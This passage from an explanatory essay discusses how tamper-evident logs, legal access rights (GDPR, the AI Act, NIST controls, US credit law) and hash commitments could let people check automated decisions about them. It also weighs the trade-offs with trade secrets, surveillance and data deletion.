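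The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, is more useful to her, and the Omnibus leaves it in place. It entitles her to a copy of the personal data the agency holds about her, which should show the 2,400, and to the correction of anything inaccurate. It is less useful for detecting a swapped model or a changed threshold, because a file of weights isn't ordinarily data about her.

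### Standards that could fill the gap

Phrases such as "appropriate to the intended purpose" leave much of the detail to technical standards. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one the EU has formally recognised for the purpose, is presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. If such a standard called for hash chains or outside witnesses, tamper evidence could become normal practice without a change to the Act.

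The European Union acknowledged in July that these standards were late, and told the Commission to have supporting measures ready for the new dates. The international bodies ISO and IEC began a project on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970. A provider that followed Sharif's IETF draft would get no such presumption.

### The United States

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53, 2020) is more explicit about tampering than the AI Act. Federal agencies must apply its controls to their information systems, whether or not those systems use AI. Control AU-9 requires an agency to protect its audit records and logging tools from unauthorised access, changes and deletion, and to alert staff when it detects any.

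Optional additions to AU-9 include write-once media, storage on a physically separate system, cryptographic protection and a rule that two people must approve certain actions. Separate storage and cryptographic protection are standard for systems where a failure would do severe harm, as is AU-10, which calls for evidence that a person or program performed an action. NIST's example of cryptographic protection is a signed hash that others can check with a public key. But an agency that holds the signing key can edit the log and sign it again, and AU-9 doesn't require it to give roots to outsiders. Agencies set their own retention periods under AU-11.

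These controls specify how an agency should guard its records from intruders and careless staff, but they don't give applicants access to those records. Sector laws go a little further. Stewart describes the US credit reporting law as one of the most developed systems in the world for explaining decisions. A lender must tell a person refused credit which specific factors counted against her, such as a high ratio of debt to income, and she can dispute errors. But she can't check that the lender calculated the ratio correctly, or find out whether removing a disputed debt would have changed the result. New York City's law on hiring software requires audits that compare results across groups, but these don't show whether one person's score was altered.

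### From regulators' records to usable evidence

Chappidi and colleagues argue that records need to be relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to the people who will judge them. A regulator might want error rates for 10,000 decisions and the vendor's risk assessment, while the applicant needs only the income, score and threshold used in her case and proof of which model ran. A log designed for the regulator can meet every legal duty and still be hard for her to use.

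Partnership on AI is a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and campaigners. Its *Requirement 9* calls for an audit trail of the information used to produce each risk score in US criminal courts. The trail should be open to defendants, their lawyers and judges. No one should be able to alter it, and an auditor should be able to reproduce the score from it.

Giving defendants access to the records is meant to guard against "criteria tinkering", in which court clerks adjust the inputs until the tool gives the score they think a defendant deserves. A defendant who reads the recorded answers can point out, for example, that the form wrongly lists her as having missed a court date.

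In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed the use of the COMPAS risk score although the defendant could not verify it. Stewart uses the case to argue for *evidentiary rights*, meaning a right to test a decision as well as to hear the reasons for it. In the finished cases in Stewart's survey, people who got access to evidence won about 94% of the time, whether the organisation had given a detailed explanation or none. The four people who received detailed explanations but no evidence all lost.

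That last number is very small, one researcher classified all the cases, and the paper's tables differ slightly on how many were lost. Stronger cases may also be the ones that get evidence. The figures suggest that an explanation is a poor substitute for being able to check, but they don't show that explanations are useless.

Under Stewart's proposal, a person could ask for access within 30 days of an adverse decision. She could then try changing the inputs up to 50 times, using the same version of the model that decided her case. Organisations would keep logs for three years, six times the AI Act's minimum, and missing evidence would count against them. If a change moved the result across the threshold, she would have grounds for appeal, though the organisation could still justify the difference.

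An agency could use one model for the real decision and then send the applicant's 50 attempts to the approved model, like a host that recognises a test. Stewart proposes surprise audits and penalties for treating tests differently. A hash of the model, signed with the original score, would help an auditor check whether the agency had switched models.

### Secrets and surveillance

More complete records expose information about more people. Chappidi and colleagues describe an employer that monitors staff with software and wants to show that any dismissal rests on evidence. It may end up recording when people tap their cards at the door and what they do on their laptops, so a record meant to hold the employer to account also documents its workers in detail.

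Vendors object that inspection would reveal trade secrets. Stewart's testing scheme partly avoids this problem because it returns scores without revealing the weights. In a 2025 case involving the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU's highest court held that citing trade secrets doesn't automatically defeat a person's right to an explanation under the GDPR. The company must give the disputed material to a regulator or court, which weighs trade secrecy against the person's right and decides how much the person may see. A tribunal could handle logs the same way.

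Deletion duties are harder to reconcile with traceability, because they can require organisations to delete data an auditor would need to repeat a check. The Omnibus lets organisations use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to test a system for bias if no other data will do. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias, or sooner if its retention period ends, and no other party may have access to it. These rules are sensible for privacy, but they mean an outside auditor may have to accept the organisation's account of its own bias test.

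A similar problem arises if a past applicant has his application erased from the vendor's training data. The vendor can keep the application's hash, so the Merkle root remains valid, but nobody can repeat the whole training run exactly.

### Publishing hashes and keeping the data elsewhere

The usual compromise is to put only hashes in the permanent log and keep the records in an ordinary database. The agency can then delete a record without breaking the log.

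Guessing can defeat a plain hash even when a record combines several personal details. Suppose the agency hashes the applicant's name, date of birth and monthly income in whole euros. Someone who knows her name can try every birth date in a century (about 36,500) with every income from 0 to 10,000 euros (10,001 values). A good graphics card can hash these roughly 365 million combinations in under a second. A neighbour who also knows her date of birth needs at most 10,001 attempts.

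Commitments prevent this, but they make deletion harder. The agency has to destroy both the record and the secret random number, including copies in backups. If either survives, someone may still be able to connect the entry to her. EU law treats disguised data as personal while its holder can link it back to someone, so the agency should probably treat the commitment as personal data until both are destroyed. Even if the commitment hides her income, an entry labelled with her case number and the time "9 March, 10:42" reveals that she dealt with the benefits agency that morning. The agency exposes much less if it publishes one root a day and gives each applicant only her own proof.

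Once the agency has erased the record and the number, the log can still show that the agency made an entry on 9 March, but not whether the entry contained 0.74 or 0.64. A dishonest agency could so erase awkward cases in the name of privacy. Agencies should therefore have to log each erasure as a new entry, with the date, the legal ground and the official responsible. An auditor should look for erasures that cluster around complaints.

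If the applicant needs her data for a legal claim, the GDPR lets her ask the agency to keep it after the agency no longer needs it. She should ask well before the six months run out. She can also keep her own copy of the record, the random number and the inclusion proof with her receipt. Then, even if the agency lawfully deletes everything it holds about her, she can still open the commitment and show a tribunal the 0.74.
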